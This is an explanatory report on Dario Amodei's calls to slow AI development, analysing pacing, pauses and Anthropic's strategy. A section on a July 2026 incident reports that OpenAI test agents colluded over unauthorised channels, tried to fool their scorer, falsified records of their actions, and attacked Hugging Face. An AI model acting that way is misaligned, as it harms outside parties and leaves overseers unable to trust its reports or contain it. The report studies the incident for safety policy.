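# Dario Amodei on slowing AI development: his stated wish and the conditions he attaches

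## Who Dario Amodei is and what is at issue

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Since September 2026 he has argued publicly that the industry should improve its models more slowly because safety work is not keeping up. He also thinks the United States should not pause on its own while China continues. Meanwhile, Anthropic is still building some of the most capable AI systems.

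AI researchers, safety campaigners and politicians disagree about whether those positions are consistent. They disagree partly about the technology and the rivals who are also building it, and partly about how much to trust a warning from the head of a company that profits from the technology he warns about.

### From biology to Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls starting out as a biologist who hoped to find better treatments for major diseases. He writes that he moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the most effective way to speed up that work. "Biologist" is a slight simplification. According to The Daily Princetonian's *'Very sharp, very ambitious'* (2026), he was a doctoral student in physics at Princeton, and ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026) says his doctorate was in biophysics. He then held a fellowship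 at Stanford's medical school, where he applied machine learning to biomedical data.

After about a year at the Chinese search company Baidu, Amodei joined Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories. In 2016 he and several colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described ways a machine-learning system might cause unintended harm, for instance through side effects of its task. *Anthropic*, a company profile written for investors by Guo, Ao and colleagues, traces the company's origins to this paper. Also in 2016, he moved to OpenAI, where he became vice-president of research and helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models from which ChatGPT descends.

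Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he gave two reasons. He and a group of colleagues had measured how language models improved with more computing power and data, and they expected the trend to hold even for models that cost billions of dollars to train. They also concluded that people building such a consequential technology had to take unusual care, and they "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". This is only one side's account of the dispute, and Guo and colleagues report another source of friction, OpenAI's change of direction after it accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019.

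Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors put a stated public mission ahead of their duty to pursue profit for shareholders. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes the company as the first major AI laboratory to go public.

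Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company. In the 2025 talk, Amodei pointed to its early investment in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer), which had no commercial value for about four years. He also cited its training of models on a written set of principles, and a policy that requires tighter security and release precautions as its models become more dangerous.

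All this rests on a theory that Amodei calls the race to the top, in which a successful, careful company pulls its rivals towards safer practice. Competitors can adopt its published techniques, and they lose recruits to it until they match its standards. In "Part 2", called the November essay here after its date, Amodei writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and a rival can copy a research programme or a policy document far more easily than a decision to go slower. Amodei also concedes that the pull is stronger when Anthropic is in front, but that being in front speeds up the whole field.

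### The puzzle

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Capabilities are what a model can do, not how safely it does it. Eleven weeks later, in the November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated that the industry needed to slow down. On 6 December he wrote on the social network X that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report. He rated the chances of China joining as "very low" and added, "but we should try".

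Amodei heads a leading AI developer, and he wants slower progress while his company keeps developing AI. This can be consistent if the best outcome is that all the leading developers slow down together, the next best is that none of them does, and the worst is that the careful ones slow down while careless ones take the lead. Someone who ranks the outcomes this way will call for a general slowdown and keep building until it happens.

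The case for continuing at full speed then depends on the ranking. It becomes much harder to defend if a careful company could slow down and lose little, or if its example would lead others to slow down too. The second possibility is awkward for Amodei because the race to the top is itself a theory that one company's example influences others. In practice, he sees some value in unilateral restraint, meaning restraint by one company or country whatever the others do. In late November he disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), and the company announced a 14-day wait before it uses new models to help build their successors.

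A less charitable reading is that Amodei's warnings are good for business. In 2025 Michael Froman, the Council's president, raised with him the cynic's view that a company advertising its mission may simply be marketing itself. In the September essay Amodei acknowledges that his calls for regulation have drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, the shaping of public rules to suit the firms they should restrain. His fortune, which passed into the billions with the stock-market listing, gives him an obvious interest in Anthropic's growth. That interest is a reason to check his premises, but it is not evidence that any particular premise is false.

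He also sees harm in delay. In the September essay, he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that forecast is right, each year of slower progress would leave people to suffer or die from diseases that AI could have cured, and a slowdown would have to prevent enough harm to justify this.

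### Frontier models, chips and the race

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build such models. Engineers train a model by feeding it huge amounts of text and practice tasks while a computer gradually adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers to improve its answers. This calculation runs on many thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. The industry calls the total amount of calculation "compute".

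Compute matters because of scaling laws. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) summarises these as the observation that AI systems improve predictably at essentially every measurable mental skill as developers add compute and training tasks. He was among the first to document this pattern, and he expects fast progress largely because of it.

In the 2025 talk, Amodei gave rough figures for two trends that operate alongside the scaling laws. Better methods cut the cost of reaching any given level of ability about fourfold each year, while spending on the best models was rising about tenfold a year. On those figures, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $250 million next year and a little over $60 million the year after. From one year to the next, a frontier developer would spend ten times as much and get four times the result per dollar, so it would put about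 forty times as much effective effort into its next model. Only the best-funded developers can therefore build the most capable models, though others can match them a year later for about a quarter of the cost.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do through a computer. It would work on its own for hours, days or weeks at a time. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and wrote that it might be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further.

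Whether such a system would be safe depends in large part on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because a model's behaviour emerges from training, whereas engineers write ordinary software line by line. Amodei likes to say that "we grow them more than we build them". Developers can test a model before release, but he told his audience in 2025 that they do not know what it is capable of until a million people are using it. They also cannot prove that a given kind of bad behaviour will never occur. Misuse is a separate danger, because a model that follows instructions perfectly could still help someone build a biological weapon.

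Amodei says that recursive self-improvement and a security incident at OpenAI changed his mind about the speed of AI development. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, and current models can do a growing share of this work. As their share rises, progress depends less on how many hours human researchers can work and more on how good the latest model is, so each improvement may shorten the wait for the next. In the September essay, Amodei writes that this process has started across the industry, including at Anthropic, and has drastically accelerated progress since roughly the summer of 2026.

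Only a few companies are in a position to take part. Until early 2025, by Amodei's count, three to five companies could produce frontier models, all of them American. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that he regarded as the first from China to match the engineering innovations of the American firms. He thought the reports of its tiny budget were misleading, since the cost fitted the trend of falling prices, but he was worried by the arrival of a capable Chinese competitor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead today, and Chinese developers are some months behind the American frontier.

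The United States tries to preserve that distance through export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Amodei has long supported them. Some people took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. In the 2025 talk, Amodei replied that because prices are falling, a billion dollars' worth of chips buys a better model every year, so keeping those chips from a rival matters more. Some chips still get past the controls. He said in the same talk that DeepSeek's supply included smuggled chips and others obtained by getting around the rules.

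### The 2023 letter and the statements since

Calls to pause AI development date from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Guo and colleagues report that more than a thousand people signed it, including Elon Musk, and quote its complaint that the laboratories were "locked in an out-of-control race". No moratorium followed. Amodei now writes that slowing down "made little sense back then", because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. According to The Express Tribune, Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, have since endorsed the September essay.

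Amodei's own public record on the subject begins with his testimony to the US Senate a few months after the letter. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay of June 2026, proposed binding safety rules for frontier models, patterned on those for aviation.

| Date | Venue | Position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Testimony, US Senate Judiciary Committee | Favours well-considered regulation of AI |
| Early 2025 | Talk, CFR | Export controls are essential to limit China's models |
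| 26 January 2026 | January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Limited rules now; stronger ones if evidence warrants them |
| June 2026 | Essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Mandatory outside testing; government may block dangerous models |
| 12 September 2026 | September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Slow capability gains so that safety work keeps up |
| 30 November 2026 | November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Slow down by law; do not stop or pause |
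| 6 December 2026 | December post, on X | No unilateral US pause; try for one including China |

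## What he has asked for: slower progress, pacing, a pause or a stop

Whether Amodei's statements of late 2026 are consistent depends on what terms such as "pacing" mean, and people in this debate use them loosely. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing means. He argues that, as a result, opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters promise benefits that would never arrive.

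### The four terms

A slowdown is anything that makes the capability of the best existing AI models grow more slowly than it otherwise would, so the term covers pacing, pauses and stops. Under pacing, capability keeps growing, but only as fast as work on alignment and safeguards allows. A pause halts that growth for a time with the intention of resuming it, while a stop halts it with no date for resuming.

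| Term | Frontier training | What sets the speed or length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Yields gains later than it would have | Any cause | Less computing power for research |
| Pacing | Continues, with waits | Progress on safety | The next model waits until outside evaluators approve its safeguards |
| Pause | Halts | A date or a condition for resuming | The six months that the 2023 open letter asked for |
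| Stop | Halts | Nothing fixed in advance | An open-ended ban |

These terms don't specify who would slow down or stop. Anthropic could pause alone, or every developer in the United States and China could pause together, and Amodei judges the two very differently. The terms also don't specify what would trigger the action. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, sorts pacing proposals partly by whether they are conditional. A conditional rule takes effect only if something happens, such as a model failing a safety test, while an unconditional rule applies from its start date.

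A pause can also become a stop without anyone deciding it should. If developers agree to halt until somebody shows how to build the next model safely, the halt may last a year or never end.

### What he and Anthropic said before September 2026

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, mentions a halt to AI progress as a possibility. It appeared two weeks before the open letter that called for a six-month pause. The statement is unsigned, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's position under Amodei than of his own opinions.

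Anthropic did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and it described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", which would be a stop. For a "near-pessimistic" case, Anthropic suggested directing everyone's efforts to safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". That would be a pause, since "in the meantime" implies that progress would resume.

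Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

In the same statement, Anthropic expressed a mild wish for slower progress. It wrote that it "might prefer" a transition lasting centuries to one lasting years or decades, but that it had to prepare for the outcome it expected. It did not propose any way to bring about the slower transition.

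Amodei sounded much firmer in August 2025 on *Cheeky Pint*, the podcast of John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Collison asked whether too much caution was the larger danger, since clumsy regulation would deprive people of a great deal if AI could raise economic growth to 10% a year. Amodei answered that he was "not at all an advocate" of stopping or pausing the technology and that he thought it "just not possible". He said that geopolitical adversaries would build AI regardless, and that even a modest proposal for restraint put "many trillions of dollars of capital" in opposition to him. An agreement with China would not remove the second obstacle. Both reasons concern whether a pause could happen, not whether it would be bad.

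Five months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he would like more time. He was on a panel with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Amodei expected AI to surpass people at everything in perhaps one or two years, while Hassabis expected it to take five to ten. According to the forum's transcript, Hassabis said that "a bit of a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting might be good, so that society could get this right, but that it would require coordination. Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines."

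Amodei soon returned to the point, saying "I wish we had five to 10 years" and asking why, if his own forecast was right, the industry could not slow down to the pace of Hassabis's. Minton Beddoes replied that Amodei could just slow down. He said no, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed. He proposed to stop selling China advanced chips. The competition would then be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

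Harvey (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm*, summed up the exchange by writing that both men would slow down a bit if they could get Chinese firms to agree. That fits Hassabis better than Amodei, who was looking for a way to slow down without China's agreement. "A bit" also understates Amodei's wish to stretch one or two years into five to ten, which would add at least three years, whereas in his September essay he wrote of gaining "even an extra year or two". By September he had also grown more cautious about coordination between rival companies, warning that some useful forms of it were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

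### Pacing, as he defines it

Amodei took the word "pacing" from a campaign by AI companies' staff. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defined pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability come into existence, either in the United States or worldwide.

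Amodei's September essay defines pacing more narrowly, as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators having time to confirm that they have done so. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-like access to an AI company; common standards and limits on "unchecked" progress among developers in democratic countries; and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

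These definitions produce some of the confusion Leicht complains about. Lifland and colleagues define pacing by its result, which is when a given capability arrives. A pause delays that arrival, so they count it as a form of pacing. Amodei defines pacing by what developers do while they build, and he excludes a halt. Two people can therefore support "pacing the frontier" and still disagree about whether anyone should stop a training run.

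In the November essay, Amodei keeps the narrower meaning and rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The case for slowing AI development rather than halting it depends largely on the third reason, that careful work can make AI safe. If that is true, slowing down reduces the danger by allowing more time for such work. Otherwise, it only postpones the harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this premise without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he does not think that operational excellence and moderate caution will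 be enough for much more powerful ones.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has put the same worry more bluntly. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls his response to the September essay. He compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. Häggström wants the driver to stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. His comparison depends on the driver learning nothing about where the edge is while the car is moving. Amodei assumes that researchers learn more about where the danger lies as they study each new model, so that developers moving more slowly would see it in time. The two therefore disagree about how much developers can learn before they reach a dangerous level of capability, and using different terms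 will not resolve that.

The November essay made pacing more concrete by proposing a waiting period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate the effect if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. The full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. These are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland calls the assumptions generous. Even so, they suggest that this part of Amodei's plan would delay progress by months, far less than the years he wished for at Davos.

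### A fixed cap on progress

A law that allowed frontier capabilities to improve by only a fixed amount each year would slow progress but not pause it, because training would continue. It is less clear whether this would count as pacing.

Capability is hard to measure on a single scale, so practical proposals limit an input to research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and cap capabilities research at 15% of the total. The rest would go to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. The company in their illustration starts with 64% going to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of recursive self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is probably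 too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

Larsen and Dean call this pacing, and it meets the AI Futures Project's definition. It only partly fits Amodei's September definition, because a cap creates time but allows the same rate of progress whether safety research is going well or badly. Lifland's reaction to the November essay indicates that Amodei is less keen on such caps than on blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Yet Amodei's own waiting period is also partly a fixed limit, since the first 60 to 90 days would run even if the evaluators were satisfied on day one.

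Pacing that is strict enough amounts to a pause. A cap of zero is a pause, and so is a conditional rule whose condition nobody can meet. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a scheme based on safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. A developer that fails to convince outside auditors must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. If that takes a year, the developer has paused for a year.

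Westover expects the opposite failure. Auditors may approve weak arguments, because nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and the pressure to continue will be large. The same rule could therefore cause a long halt or hardly any slowdown, depending on how strictly auditors apply it. Amodei's definition has the same weakness, because "adequate time" could mean two weeks or a decade until somebody specifies who decides and by what standard.

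### A delay in release but not in training

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it then. According to Core views, the company used it for safety research and released it only once the gap between Claude and other available models had narrowed. Anthropic showed restraint and gave up an early start in the market, but this was not a slowdown in the strict sense, because the more capable model already existed and the company could go on to build the next one.

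Delaying a release can slow frontier progress indirectly. Competitors cannot copy a product they have not seen or train their own models on its outputs, and the developer earns less for its next training run. In 2022 these indirect effects may have mattered most. They matter less once a developer's own models do much of its research, because an unreleased model can still help develop its successor.

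In his June 2026 essay, Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. By November, according to a quotation in Lifland's reaction, he wanted the government to be able to block internal training and internal use too. Westover gives a further reason for controls that go beyond release, which is that thieves could steal a company's research discoveries and use them elsewhere, even if the company never built a dangerous model itself.

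Unlike a delayed release, the waiting period would let a developer sell its new model on the first day, but would bar it from using that model to improve the next one. It would therefore slow development, though customers might not notice any delay.

### A halt by one company

If Anthropic alone halted its training, other companies would keep advancing the frontier. A halt by a leading company with a two-month lead could hold the frontier still for two months at most, unless other companies also chose to halt. A halt by a company in second place might not affect the frontier at all.

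That makes the bracketed promise in the November essay, "we would stop", hard to classify. It commits Anthropic to stop unilaterally if it comes to believe nobody can build AI safely. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, who understood Anthropic's earlier safety policy as a similar promise, that the company "would stop building" tools whose capabilities outstripped its ability to control them.

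The two conditions would lead to different results if a company lost control of one generation of models but still believed that safe AI was possible in principle. The company would stop under the pledge as Myers West understood it, but under the November wording it might just take longer over the next model, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run by six weeks that autumn.

### Did he change his mind?

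The charge of inconsistency is older than the essays on pacing. After the *Cheeky Pint* interview, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, said that Amodei's answer conflicted with Core views. The commenter also accused him of ignoring Anthropic's rule to allow for a pessimistic scenario until it had good evidence against one, and said the company plainly had no such evidence.

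The first half of this charge is weaker than it looks, because Core views made a halt depend on evidence that safety was unsolvable or nearly so, and left the halting to the world's institutions. Amodei could believe that and still oppose a pause in 2025, when he did not think the evidence had arrived. The difficulty is the word "impossible". If rival states and trillions of dollars make a pause impossible, they also make it impossible in a pessimistic scenario, and Anthropic's plan for that scenario could not work. Amodei's best answer would be that proof of danger changes what is possible, since governments and investors who resist a pause today might demand one after seeing it. Core views relies on this idea in its passage on sounding the alarm.

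The point about evidence is stronger, especially after the November essay. In 2023 Anthropic assumed it might be in a pessimistic scenario and needed evidence before it would relax. In November 2026 Amodei starts from the belief that safe AI is possible and would stop if he came to believe otherwise. Someone unsure whether AI can be made safe would be wary under the first rule but keep building under the second.

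The best defence of his overall position also comes from LessWrong. Replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the commenter RogerDearnaley uses rough odds to defend asking everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance when a competitor does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by dropping out. A general slowdown would be better than either if it raised the odds to, say, 90%.

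The result depends on the odds, which are based on the assumptions that Anthropic is markedly safer than its competitors and that its presence does not make them hurry. Mowshowitz disputes the second assumption, arguing that Anthropic induces others to race by racing itself. If competitors would slow down without Anthropic in the race, the 60% might rise to 80% or more, and the case against stopping would fail.

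*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) offers a less flattering account that is also consistent. It infers from the company's conduct that Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research before going further. On this reading, Anthropic favours a pause, but a later one, at a time it chooses. Amodei's statements do not describe such a plan, and the November essay denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

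Amodei says that by September he had changed his mind and no longer thought investing in safety was enough. He had already expressed a wish for more time at Davos, and his company had hinted at it in 2023, but by September he also had a plan for slowing down and had committed Anthropic to the first step. He consistently opposed a unilateral pause by the United States, from the *Cheeky Pint* interview to the December post.

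Some of the remaining tension between Amodei's statements comes from the different questions he was asked. Collison asked about the cost of holding AI back, and Minton Beddoes asked why Amodei did not slow down on his own. Being able to restrain AI is also different from deciding to do so. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing only for himself, uses the term "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. A person can want the world to have that ability, and work on the inspections it needs, without wanting to use it fully today.

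On 30 November Amodei called pausing undesirable without distinguishing a pause by one country from a pause by all, but six days later he wrote that the United States should try for a pause that included China. One of his three reasons in November, the fear that authoritarian states will build AI first, is a reason only against a pause that those states do not join. The other two, the benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely, are reasons against any pause. Either he changed his view of a global pause within a week or he worded the November sentence more broadly than he meant. Careless wording is likelier, because Anthropic had already raised the possibility of a global pause in early June 2026, in a blog post on recursive self-improvement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the objection that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, along with an analyst's view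 that the post was mostly strategic marketing.

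## Why he thinks more time would make AI safer

Amodei wants a slowdown because he believes researchers would use the extra time to make AI safer. This rests on his broader view that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. In the November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is wrong and the chance is fixed, a slowdown would delay the danger without reducing it.

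### The argument from time

The argument in the September essay has three premises:

1. Capabilities are now improving faster than the work that makes AI safe.
2. Today's models are advanced enough to teach researchers how AI systems go wrong and how to build them well.
3. Researchers who had an extra year or two before models reached "critical levels of capability" would use it to make large advances in alignment.

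Amodei concludes that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He says it would also give the public more time to debate how society should use AI, but his argument is mainly about alignment.

Amodei rejects the same argument as it was made in 2023. He writes that the question then was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models could not carry out tasks coherently on their own, and they were not capable of serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Researchers could not have studied why a model deceives its testers when no model was able to do so. Using those models to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

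The comparison with bacteria covers only laboratory research. Governments could have used the time after 2023 to build inspection systems and write laws. That work takes years and does not require a capable model, so an earlier start would have helped. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark point out that past arms-control regimes took decades to build and that "We don't have that long."

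Someone might also make the same comparison in 2029, describing the models of 2026 as bacteria. Amodei's best reply is that deception, cheating and hacking have now appeared in models, so researchers can study them directly. That is convincing for those failures, but it barely addresses any that emerge only in much more capable systems.

### What surprised him

Amodei says he changed his mind in 2026 because of recursive self-improvement and an incident at OpenAI. In a September interview with CBS News, he called the "exponential" growth of AI a warning sign and said he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026).

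It is odd that this surprised Amodei, since he helped document the scaling laws and had written in January that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. If someone with such a short forecast still underestimated the speed, that is a reason for the industry to leave itself a margin for error, and for readers to treat the dates in his other forecasts as rough.

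### Anthropic's figures on automated research

The best public evidence for recursive self-improvement at Anthropic is Favaro and Clark's post of 4 June 2026, published by the Anthropic Institute, the company's arm for research on AI's effects on society. Fortune (2026) described the post as urging an industry-wide pause, but Favaro and Clark argued only that the world should have the option to pause. Most of the post is about measurements of how much work Claude does inside the company.

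| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code added to its codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, from low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines, however important or trivial |
| Code added per engineer per day | In the second quarter of 2026, 8 times the 2024 level | Measures quantity, not quality |
| Research staff's estimates of their own output | Median of about 4 times what they would produce without AI | A poll of 130 people in March 2026, with no objective check |
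| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 52-fold in April 2026, from about 3-fold in May 2025 | Depends on how inefficient the starting code was |
| Choice of the next step in a research session | Claude's choice beat the human's in 64% of cases in April 2026, from 51% in November 2025 | Anthropic picked moments when the human had taken a detour |

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and it expects that the real gain behind the fourfold estimate was somewhat lower too. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic also ran a second test of Claude's choice of research steps, using 127 moments when the human had made a strong choice. Claude's suggestion was judged better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model was the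 judge in both tests.

Successive Claude models have got better at the particular research tasks covered by the tests of training code and of research steps. But none of the figures in the table measures how much sooner Anthropic's next model arrives because of Claude's help. An engineer can write code eight times as fast while the next model arrives only a little sooner, because other parts of the work still take as long as before. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. If coding takes up half the time needed to build a better model, making it eight times faster would make the whole job about 1.8 times faster, and even instantaneous coding would only double the speed.

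Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude produces it, and its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

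The post also gives results from public tests of capabilities. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. Anthropic says this length now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven.

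That supports Amodei's claim that progress has sped up, but does not show that automated research caused it. Anthropic's figures also stop in May, just before the period when he says AI began advancing "drastically faster".

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running commands and reacting to the results. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they exploit software flaws, and had meant to isolate them from one another.

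OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

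Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks because of a flaw in the test. Unable to pass honestly, they tried to fool the automated scorer. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could inform the group. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

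The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified passages, all small in scale. The agents did this because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

Amodei writes that the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". That fairly describes how they cooperated, but it could suggest a grander purpose than the investigators found. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test. This is hardly reassuring, since training rewards models for high scores, and these agents attacked an outside company to get one.

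The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

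One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If so, developers also need agents that do not try to break out, which is a problem for alignment research.

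The incident supports Amodei's claim that current models are worth studying. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which show agents deciding to cheat, recruiting others and hiding what they had done. No model in 2023 could have produced such material. But the investigators relied on unreliable AI readers, which suggests that more time is not enough by itself. Researchers will also need better tools to learn from what they collect.

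### His forecast for 2027

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay (March to September 2027), a swarm like this one could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

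He calls this a worry and gives no probability. The forecast depends on agents becoming much more capable while their alignment stays about as poor as it was in July. Fist and Khan write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months. At that rate, agents would be about two to five times as capable by the time Amodei has in mind. Nobody knows whether that is enough to take over the internet.

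The forecast also depends on defenders, who can use the same models as attackers to find software flaws. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to one of Anthropic's models, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that the difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to repairing them quickly enough. A slowdown therefore has a fairly clear use in cybersecurity, because each extra month lets defenders repair more known flaws.

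### Does automation speed up AI as much as he assumes?

Amodei attributes the recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build more AI, citing accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, took a more cautious view in an August 2026 article on the blog Noahpinion.

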